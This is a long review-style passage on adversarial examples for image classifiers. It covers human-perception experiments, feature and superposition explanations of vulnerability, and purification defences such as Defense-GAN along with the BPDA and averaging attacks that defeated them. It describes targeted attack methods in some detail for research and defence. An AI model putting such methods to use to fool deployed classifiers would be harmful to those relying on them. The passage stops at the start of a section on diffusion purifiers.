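Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used photographs from three pairs of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. They optimised each perturbation to make ten networks all give the picture the other label in its pair, to help the effect transfer to the human brain. An extra layer in front of each network blurred the picture towards its edges, much as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, which is four times the common limit of 8/255 and enough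 for people to notice.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, to interrupt further visual processing. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". With so little viewing time, they were wrong on about a quarter of the unaltered pictures, so even a weak effect of the perturbation could show in their answers.

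Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down on the same photograph. The flipped version contains the same changes, but they no longer line up with the animal. It changed the answers of two test networks on less than 1.5 percent of pictures. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and reports an average difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

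Someone shown a cat perturbed towards "dog" might answer "dog" because the picture looks like a dog to them, or because they cannot make out the cat and guess, which gives "dog" about half the time. To separate these explanations, Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", with the choices "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only made the picture harder to recognize, the answers should have split evenly. Participants chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, which is the study's best evidence that the perturbation pushes people towards a particular label.

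### The cat that looks like a dog

The study's best-known picture shows a cat that looks like a dog after the perturbation, even when people look at it for a long time. Elsayed and colleagues did not use this picture in the experiment, but chose it as an illustration because the original cat already looked somewhat like a dog. They point out that typical pictures in the experiment did not fool people who had time to look.

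Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, class the picture as an ambiguous image rather than an adversarial example. They also object that the experiment used only pairs of similar classes, under conditions where people often make mistakes anyway. The experiment measured a few extra errors per hundred glimpses, which is little evidence of how often a perturbation could make someone looking normally mistake an ordinary cat for a dog.

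### Unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5 percent with the perturbation and 8.9 percent when the perturbation was flipped. They concede that the perturbation may simply have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see.

They then designed a test that avoids this problem. People saw two versions of one photograph, for example an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". In some trials they had to pick the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Neither picture shows a cat or a truck, so people could not choose based on the omelette itself. A general loss of image quality cannot explain their choices either, because the choices changed with the question.

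With changes of 2/255, people picked the version that matched the question 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations picked it 85.3 percent of the time. Larger changes affected people more, but even at 16/255 they made relatively few errors when asked what a single picture showed.

### Human faces that people call monkeys

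In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues got much larger effects by modelling the brain. They recorded face-responsive neurons in monkeys and fitted a network to predict the responses of 22 of them. They used the network's gradients to alter photographs of human faces until the predicted responses resembled those to monkey faces. In one variant, they instead maximised the response of a single model neuron.

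For comparison, the researchers altered the same kind of photographs in other ways. One method blended the human face with a monkey face. Another used CycleGAN, a GAN that learns to translate one category of image into another without matched examples. They also computed ordinary adversarial images against 14 networks.

Online participants saw each picture for at least a second and then chose between "human" and "monkey". At the highest of ten noise levels, where a pixel value typically changed by about 28/255, the brain-based methods succeeded 46 to 65 percent of the time. Untargeted distortions such as blur succeeded at most 14 percent of the time. CycleGAN was much less effective on people, although it did best on the monkeys' neurons. Their responses to 21 percent of its pictures resembled responses to monkey faces. Pictures tailored to networks had little effect on people or neurons.

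Other label changes were easier and needed no model of the brain. Blending a monkey face with an aligned human face made people answer "human" 77 percent of the time. Blending a noise pattern with a face made them see a face 94 percent of the time, probably partly because people tend to see faces in random patterns.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much an image must change for the attack to succeed half the time. For human faces altered to look like monkeys, the mean squared change was 750 for people and 2.1 for networks. This is a typical change per pixel of about 27 for people and 1.5 for networks, on a scale of 0 to 255. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers could optimise images directly against the networks but not against people.

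### Better guidance from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations computed on a classifier can also strongly influence which category people choose for a picture if the classifier is adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran targeted PGD on such networks and on an ordinary one. They showed people each perturbed picture for 200 milliseconds, without a masking pattern, and asked them to choose among nine categories, including cat and dog.

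With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the adversarially trained network led people to choose the attacker's target about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When the attack only had to move the network away from the correct label, about 90 percent of people's answers did not match the original category. Neither perturbations from the ordinary network nor blending in a picture of the target category within the same budget steered people toward the target, so the result depended on the specific changes generated with the adversarially trained network.

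Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random noise of the same size does not stop people from recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But the budget of 30 is large compared with those of most attacks. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change each value by about 20/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would use only about 12 of the 30.

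### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a neural network's mistakes. In their first experiment, people saw 48 odd patterns that the network had confidently labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". They guessed which of two labels the network had given, and were right 74 percent of the time. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88 percent of them did better than chance.

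That last figure is the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, so it can be high even when most answers differ from the machine's. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant who matched the machine on two of the 48 pictures was already above chance. Average agreement was about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing, and nobody agreed with the machine on even half the pictures.

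Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were relying on simple clues. A network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", so they offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since each could also contain such a curve. Over ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, people picked the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance. With randomly chosen alternatives, they picked it 49.8 percent of the time.

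One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used perturbed handwritten digits, which are closer to the altered cat. People had to pick the label the machine had given each digit, and could not choose the original one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people picked the machine's label 16 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Even a much higher rate would not have meant that people misread the digits, because the instructions ruled out the answer they would normally have given.

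Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Neither a classifier with a fixed list of labels nor a person who has to press one of two buttons can indicate this difference.

### Were people fooled, or did the picture change?

People in these experiments may answer "dog" because they share some of the machine's weakness, and the perturbation misleads them about a picture that still shows a cat. Alternatively, a large enough perturbation may add real dog features to the picture, which would make "dog" a correct description.

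The tests with very small changes suggest that people and networks share a weakness. A change of 2/255 is too faint to form a recognisable animal, yet it influences people in the same direction as networks. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The weakness is slight in people, though. It appears only when they compare two nearly identical pictures, and it then shifts about two choices in a hundred.

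The large effects suggest that the perturbations add features of the target that people recognise, rather than making people misperceive the original image. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70 percent of the time. Noise contains no animal to misperceive, so the perturbation must have supplied the features people recognised. Their untargeted results also changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas mistakes caused by haste should become rarer with more time. In the monkey-face study, the change needed for 50 percent success was about half the distance from a human face to the nearest of 250 real monkey faces.

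Elsayed and colleagues' result lies between these cases. Their changes were large, but people given enough time generally still saw the original object, so the brief glimpse caused real errors.

Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that people have any equivalent of the machine's weakness. They propose a test in which someone must change a photograph of bananas by at most 1 percent of the pixel range, about 2.5/255, so that people who see it for 100 to 200 milliseconds call it a crocodile. They predict that nobody will manage this, although the same budget is enough to fool a standard network. None of the experiments above contradicts them. Gaziv and colleagues used an L2 budget nearly eight times what the proposed limit allows, and the shift at 2/255 was far too weak to change what people call a picture.

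### When is the machine's label an error?

Elsayed and colleagues state that counting every answer other than the original label as wrong assumes the perturbation has not changed the true class. This assumption is safe for changes as small as 1.5/255, the average Carlini and Wagner needed for random ImageNet targets, since nothing in the human studies suggests that people would stop seeing a cat after so small a change.

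The assumption that an attacked picture still fits its original label is less safe for small pictures and adversarially trained classifiers, even at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best adversarially trained classifier. From this small study, they estimate that people would give the original label to only about 90 percent of attacked pictures, because the rest no longer fit it. A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would therefore score about 90 percent, since the test counts any answer other than the original label as an error.

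Fort (2025) describes a lecture demonstration in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Changes of at most 8/255 had made a classifier label a house "road" and a sea "mountain", and most of the audience, choosing from a short list, chose the same labels. The demonstration was informal and used two pictures, and Fort had helped design the classifier. But if people who see only the altered picture also call it a road, it is hard to say that the classifier was fooled.

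Human judgement is also the only standard for pictures generated from scratch. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched BigGAN's latent vectors for pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "golden retriever" and the other "lion". Ten people chose between the two labels for each of the 1,008 pictures, with no time limit. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86 percent of the time, so there was usually a clear human answer to compare with the classifiers' labels.

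Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers on 49 to 51 percent of the pictures aimed at it, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. The average over all four had to be 50 percent, because on every picture one of the two classifiers agreed with the person and the other disagreed. A fairer measure comes from 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Training against small perturbations therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will agree with people about new pictures.

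Human judgement can serve as the standard only if the experiment lets people say what they see, which takes several people, enough time and more than two possible answers. A choice between "cat" and "dog" after a brief glimpse can reveal a slight bias, but it cannot establish what the picture shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step in this direction with digits. Its 246 participants could choose any digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers recorded the spread of answers for nearly 20,000 generated pictures instead of assigning each a single correct label.

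## Experiments and theory on why a chosen wrong label is reachable

If a classifier recognises real dogs partly by subtle statistical patterns, an attacker may be able to get the label "dog" by adding those patterns to a photograph of a cat. Researchers have tested this idea by training new networks on attacked pictures. Two other explanations concern how a network stores what it has learned and how many numbers a picture contains.

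### Training a network on cats labelled "dog"

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built training sets in which most of the pictures look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Choose a target label for each photograph, for example "dog" for a cat.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD to make the classifier output "dog". On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly.
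4. Save the altered photograph with the label "dog" and discard the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on the altered photographs only, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The target label was random in one version and fixed in the other, so that every cat in the second version received the same wrong label. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

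| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet combines 203 ImageNet labels into nine groups of animals, but 118 of those labels are dog breeds. Unless the test set was balanced, a network that always output "dog" would be right more than half the time, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

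The fixed targets are the stricter test. If every picture of a cat has the label "dog", a network can fit its training data perfectly by learning what cats look like and calling them dogs. It would then get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. On CIFAR-10, however, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs and the shifted label to only 16.2 percent. The perturbations were the only place it could have learned to recognise real dogs, so they must contain something that is also in real dog photographs.

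### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a non-robust feature. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number. With only two classes, let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.4 for dogs and −0.4 for cats, and an attacker can move it by 1 in either direction. The feature helps tell dogs from cats in ordinary pictures, but an attack can shift the averages to −0.6 for dogs and 0.6 for cats, so that it points to the wrong label. A second feature averages 0.8 for dogs and −0.8 for cats, and the attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Its averages under attack are still at least 0.7 for dogs and at most −0.7 for cats, so it still points to the right label.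 Ordinary training favors using both features because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. With fixed targets, a new network trained on the resulting images classified only 5.8 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5 percent. It had learned from the visible content of the training images because the perturbations no longer contained a strong hidden pattern.

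Perturbations may also contain faint traces of features that people can see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy reached with random targets. The traces are less likely to explain the fixed-target result, because there the visible features of the original animal point to the wrong label.

Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the altered pictures pass on the first network's behaviour to the second, a form of distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the pictures cannot just be encoding the first network's weights. If the pictures pass on the features that the first network uses, that matches the hypothesis.

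### Adversarial examples without a useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are aberrations of one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. He searched for pictures that one network labels "dog" while other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, still label them "cat". Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with ordinary perturbations and with perturbations that fooled only one network. A new network trained on the ordinary kind reached 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. Training on the other kind gave 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about the same as guessing.

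Crawford and colleagues call the second kind adversarial bugs and developed a score to tell the two apart. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their outputs, written F. For a cat altered to be labelled "dog", the score is

distance between F(x) and F(x′) ÷ average distance between F for an ordinary cat and F for an ordinary dog

A score of 1 means the alteration changes the other networks' output as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would. A score near 0 means their output barely changes, and the picture counts as a bug. The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.1.

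| Largest change per value | Ordinary network | Network trained with SAM | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, bugs are common only among the smallest successful changes. They are almost absent at 8/255, presumably because the features a network learns from its data also shape the gradients that PGD follows.

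Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at about 3.3/255, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. Bugs and non-robust features therefore seem to be separate weaknesses.

Bugs, the examples built to fool only one network, are also easily undone by small changes to the picture. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures, as they had done with the training pictures. Ordinary targeted examples kept the target label 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for bugs, and 85.7 percent of bugs went back to their original label.

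The score is limited evidence about chosen labels because it rises whenever the other networks change their output, even if the output moves towards "fox" instead of "dog". All the networks also share one architecture, but a chosen label often fails to transfer between architectures. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features rather than two distinct groups.

### Three features in two dimensions

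The feature hypothesis describes what the perturbations contain, but not how a small change has such a large effect inside the network. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the layer's outputs. The last layer of ResNet-18, for example, describes a picture with 512 numbers, so at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. With 1,000 ImageNet labels, some of the label directions must overlap. This usually does little harm because an ordinary picture contains only a few features.

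Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, the cat logit and the dog logit. Evidence for a cat moves the output along (1, 0), and evidence for a dog moves it along (0, 1). Evidence for a fox moves it along (−0.71, 0.71), a direction set by training. A picture with 0.6 units of cat evidence, 0.5 of dog and none of fox produces (0.6, 0.5), so the label is "cat".

Adding 0.1 units of fox evidence raises the "dog" logit and lowers the "cat" logit, changing the output to about (0.53, 0.57). The label is now "dog", although the picture's dog evidence has not increased and its cat evidence is still the strongest. If the layer had a third number reserved for foxes, the same change would not have affected either logit.

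Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the most efficient change under an L2 budget. In a simple linear network where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, the attacker should change each feature in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_dog − v_cat)

This gives −1 for cat evidence, +1 for dog evidence and +1.41 for fox evidence, so the fox evidence should change most. If training had instead placed fox at (0.71, 0.71), the fox value would be zero, because fox evidence would raise both logits equally. Both arrangements fit three features into two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine which attack works. The formula compares only "cat" and "dog" and does not cover the other labels.

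### Varying the amount of superposition

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which every input is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the correct answer after an attack, which is impossible with photographs. Their networks had to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer numbers than classes.

With two numbers in that layer, accuracy under attack was 98.7 percent for two classes, 75.8 percent for four, 31.0 percent for six and 11.1 percent for eight. With five numbers, it fell from 92.0 percent for five classes to 33.5 percent for twenty. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts at each tested attack size produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. The changes PGD found in the compressed networks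 were close to those the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found a similar relationship in networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, though it dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition, so the two seem to influence each other.

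Neither set of artificial experiments measured how often an attacker could force a chosen label. Stevinson and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, and Gorton and Lewis designed their attack to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible.

The experiments also suggest that an attack transfers from one network to another if the two networks' features overlap in the same way. When the inputs in Stevinson and colleagues' data were independent, each training run arranged the features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When certain inputs tended to occur in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred.

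### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the labels. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". These side effects matched predictions based on the overlaps between label directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

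The width of this layer hardly affected how vulnerable the classifiers were. After changes of at most 2/255, accuracy was 11.5 percent when the layer had two numbers and 13.8 percent when it had ten. Overlap between the label directions therefore helps explain the form of an attack on these networks, but removing most of the overlap does not stop the attack. Superposition in earlier layers could still cause the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

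Nobody can measure superposition directly in the earlier layers of ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis studied them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Images altered with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary pictures in the last group of layers. Both results fit the theory, but nobody has yet changed superposition in a real classifier and then measured its vulnerability.

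### How the number of pixels affects the choice of target

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose experiments in June 2026 found attacks easier at higher resolution, also have a theory of why choosing the target should add little difficulty. They define targeted risk in three ways, each based on the probability that a suitable picture exists within the budget, whether or not an attacker can find it:

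- **One pair of classes.** Risk(i→j) is the probability that a random picture x of class i has some x′ within distance ε for which C(x′) = j.
- **One target.** Risk(j) is the average of Risk(i→j) over all the other classes i.
- **All targets.** The overall risk is the average of Risk(i→j) over all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of m classes.

If the risk is 0.9 from cat to dog and 0.5 from fox to dog, then the risk for the target "dog" is 0.7. The main theorem covers the first definition, so it applies to every pair separately. Take a picture of class i with n values between 0 and 1, and choose a mean squared change γ. With a probability of at least

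1 − Uᵢ e^(−πnγ)

the picture either already has the label j or can be given it with a mean squared change of at most

γ · ( 1 + 2 √( ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ) ) )²

Here Uᵢ is the highest probability density of class i, and V₀ is the smallest share of all possible pictures that the classifier assigns to any one label. As n grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1, and the extra difficulty of choosing the target disappears.

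The proof uses a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. If a region fills half of the space of possible pictures, all but a fraction e^(−πr²) of the space lies within a distance r of it. The region labelled "dog" may be much smaller, so the proof first extends it until it fills half the space. The distance this takes depends on V₀ but not on n, whereas the distance covered by a fixed change per pixel grows with √n, so in a large enough picture the extension is small by comparison.

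Suppose 1,000 labels share the space equally and γ corresponds to a typical change of one step out of 255. The theorem's limit for a targeted attack is then 14.6 steps for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and 2.5 steps for a 299-by-299-pixel one.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that V₀ does not shrink as pictures get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the average share is 1/m for m labels. But the smallest share can be far below the average, since most possible pictures are noise, which a classifier might assign to just a few labels.

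The theorem also needs Uᵢ to stay bounded, and the researchers' own measurements contradict this. They estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds all the pictures of one class and is aligned with their main directions of variation. For vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. Such small volumes imply an enormous density, which pushes the guaranteed probability below zero. The exact numbers are uncertain because the estimates relied on many altered copies of each photograph, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for real images.

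Their experiments support the theorem's prediction only in part. On pictures of food, targeted attacks needed 3.56 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.63 times at 400 by 400. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool at every resolution. On AI-generated scenes, the ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.27 at 128 by 128 but rose to 3.90 at 400 by 400. The researchers attribute such exceptions to numerical noise, because the changes there are tiny. The network that was hardest to fool on these scenes also varied with resolution, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of image size.

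### Tests that could separate the explanations

The feature and superposition accounts are compatible, because the first describes patterns in the data and the second describes how a network stores them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful on ordinary pictures. Under all three accounts, many small, coordinated changes should move a score much further than random noise does, as in the linear example.

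The two explanations differ on what would remove the vulnerability. If non-robust features are the cause, a network with plenty of dimensions should still be vulnerable, because it would still learn any faint pattern that predicts the label. If superposition is the main cause, the extra dimensions should reduce the vulnerability. Every attack on Stevinson and colleagues' uncompressed networks failed, but their artificial data contained no faint second pattern to exploit. Adding one and repeating the attacks would test the two explanations directly.

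Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between networks, by training five architectures on their fixed-target pictures. Attacks, including targeted ones, transferred more often to the architectures that were more accurate on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks share non-robust features. However, in the artificial data with independent inputs, only 5 percent of attacks transferred, even though all the networks had the same useful evidence to learn from. Repeating the relabelling experiment with networks known to arrange the same features differently would show whether shared features are enough for attacks to transfer.

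Some evidence suggests that changing the training data alone does not solve the problem. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave 48.2 percent accuracy under a small L2 attack, compared with 4.5 percent for training on the original images. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this and attacked with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. Their score suggested that most of the successful attacks used features rather than bugs, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again from data meant to exclude them.

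The theory of input dimension and the superposition account make different predictions about which targets are easy to reach. The theory of input dimension applies to any classifier and sets the same limit on the change needed for all labels with the same share of the input space. The superposition account predicts that "dog" is easier to reach from "cat" than "airplane" is, because networks tend to place the directions for similar classes close together. Comparing the change needed for each pair of classes with the overlap between their directions and with the target's share of the space would show which is the better predictor.

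Researchers could also enlarge small photographs by repeating each pixel, which adds dimensions without adding detail, and train networks on the enlarged pictures. If these networks were easier to attack, the number of dimensions would itself be a cause. Otherwise, the finer patterns in real high-resolution photographs would be a more likely cause. An earlier study tried this with handwritten digits, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the pictures were so simple.

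## Defences that clean the image, and what renewed attacks found

If a perturbation makes a classifier label a cat "dog", a defender can try to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture, without changing the classifier. Researchers have built such purifiers from GANs, image compressors and diffusion models since 2018. Many looked strong when first published but did far worse against attacks designed for them.

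### Defense-GAN step by step

A GAN trained only on unaltered pictures learns to draw digits or clothes, but has no reason to learn to draw adversarial patterns. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used this to clean pictures:

1. Train a GAN on the classifier's training pictures, without attacks and without labels, and keep the generator G.
2. When a picture x arrives, draw a random latent vector z and compare G(z) with x.
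3. Adjust z by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps to bring G(z) closer to x.
4. Repeat from several other random latent vectors and keep the best result, z*.
5. Give the classifier G(z*) instead of x.

In symbols, the defence solves

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

and outputs the label C(G(z*)).

The restarts in step 4 matter because the search can get stuck. For a handwritten 7, one starting point might lead to a generated 1 at a squared distance of 30, and another to a generated 7 at a distance of 12. With only the first start, the classifier would see a clear 1 and label it "1". Samangouei and colleagues found that the number of restarts had a very large effect on accuracy. Too few search steps give a poor copy, while too many let the generator reproduce part of the perturbation. The researchers mostly used 200 steps and 10 restarts.

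They also proposed using the remaining distance between x and G(z*) to detect attacks, since a picture that is far from even its best copy may be adversarial.

### First results

The original Defense-GAN paper tested only untargeted attacks. On handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of four undefended classifiers to between 3 and 14 percent. With Defense-GAN, the classifiers were 91.6 to 98.9 percent accurate under the same attack, close to the 96.2 to 99.7 percent they reached without any attack. On pictures of clothing, accuracy with Defense-GAN was 63 to 90 percent after a one-step attack.

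The attacker in these tests knew everything, including the random starting vectors, but to use that knowledge had to calculate how each pixel affects the result of 200 successive search steps. Samangouei and colleagues considered this difficulty a strength of the design. Under the one-step attack, one classifier kept 94.7 percent accuracy when the search took 25 steps and 98.8 percent when it took 200. But the longer search may only have made the attacker's gradient less useful, without removing any adversarial pictures.

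### A substitute for the broken gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the gradient was indeed the problem. The Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no limit on the size of the change, so an attacker could turn a 3 into a 7. An attack with no limit should succeed on every picture if it works properly, and one that fails has got stuck. Athalye and colleagues found unusable gradients like this in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018.

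Their remedy was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write g for the purifier and f for the classifier's loss, so that the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)). BPDA runs the real purifier to get g(x), but when it calculates the gradient it replaces the purifier with a simpler function. If the purifier returns roughly the picture it received, the simplest choice is to pretend that it does nothing:

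∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 117 and 118 both become 128, so the true slope is zero and gives an ordinary attack no direction in which to change the pixel. BPDA ignores the rounding when it estimates the slope. If lowering the 128 would make the classifier more likely to answer "dog", BPDA lowers the original value a step at a time. At 111 the purifier's output drops to 96, so lowering the original value from 118 by 7 lowers the classifier's input by 32.

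BPDA worked well against several purifiers. PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model that predicts one pixel at a time, had a claimed accuracy of 46 percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9 percent.

The renewed attacks also provided some of the few results on chosen labels. Another defence cleaned ImageNet photographs by methods such as JPEG compression or rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Its strongest versions had kept over 60 percent accuracy in the original tests. BPDA, combined with averaging over the defence's random choices, forced a randomly chosen target label on every photograph, though the typical change was fairly large, at about 13/255.

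### The two weak points of Defense-GAN

Against Defense-GAN, BPDA reduced accuracy on digits no further than 55 percent. The successful changes had an L2 size of up to about 4, equivalent to turning 16 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

Athalye and colleagues had tried something else first. They searched the latent vectors for a generated digit that looked like the original but that the classifier mislabelled:

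minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

Here ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets its weight. The search found such a digit every time, with an average L2 change of 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial pictures, even though its training data contained none. A perfect purifier would pass such a picture to the classifier unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. The alarm would not help either, because the remaining distance would be zero.

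These pictures nevertheless failed against the real Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect. Even when the generator can draw a picture exactly, gradient descent returns a slightly different one, and the difference is often enough to restore the correct label. This accidental error is poor protection, since an attacker can plan for it.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, did so. They looked for a latent vector whose picture stays misclassified even when the purifier misses it slightly:

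maximise E[ m( G(z) + σu ) ] subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ ≤ 4

The function m measures how far the strongest wrong label leads the correct one, u is a random direction of length 1, and σ is the size of the expected miss. Each step averages over 100 random directions, much as expectation over transformation averages over many camera views of a printed object.

The new attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy from 55 to 3 percent with 20,000 search steps, the setting Athalye and colleagues had used. With the original 200 steps, the purifier's output varies more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried several values of σ for each picture and reduced accuracy to 5 percent. They allowed no larger a change to each picture than the BPDA test had. The attack counted any wrong label as a success, so the 3 percent figure does not measure how often an attacker could force a chosen label, such as "8" for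 a picture of a 3.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as purifiers. The defender first adds noise n of strength σ to the incoming picture, then lets the model D remove it, and the classifier labels the result:

C( D( x + σn ) )

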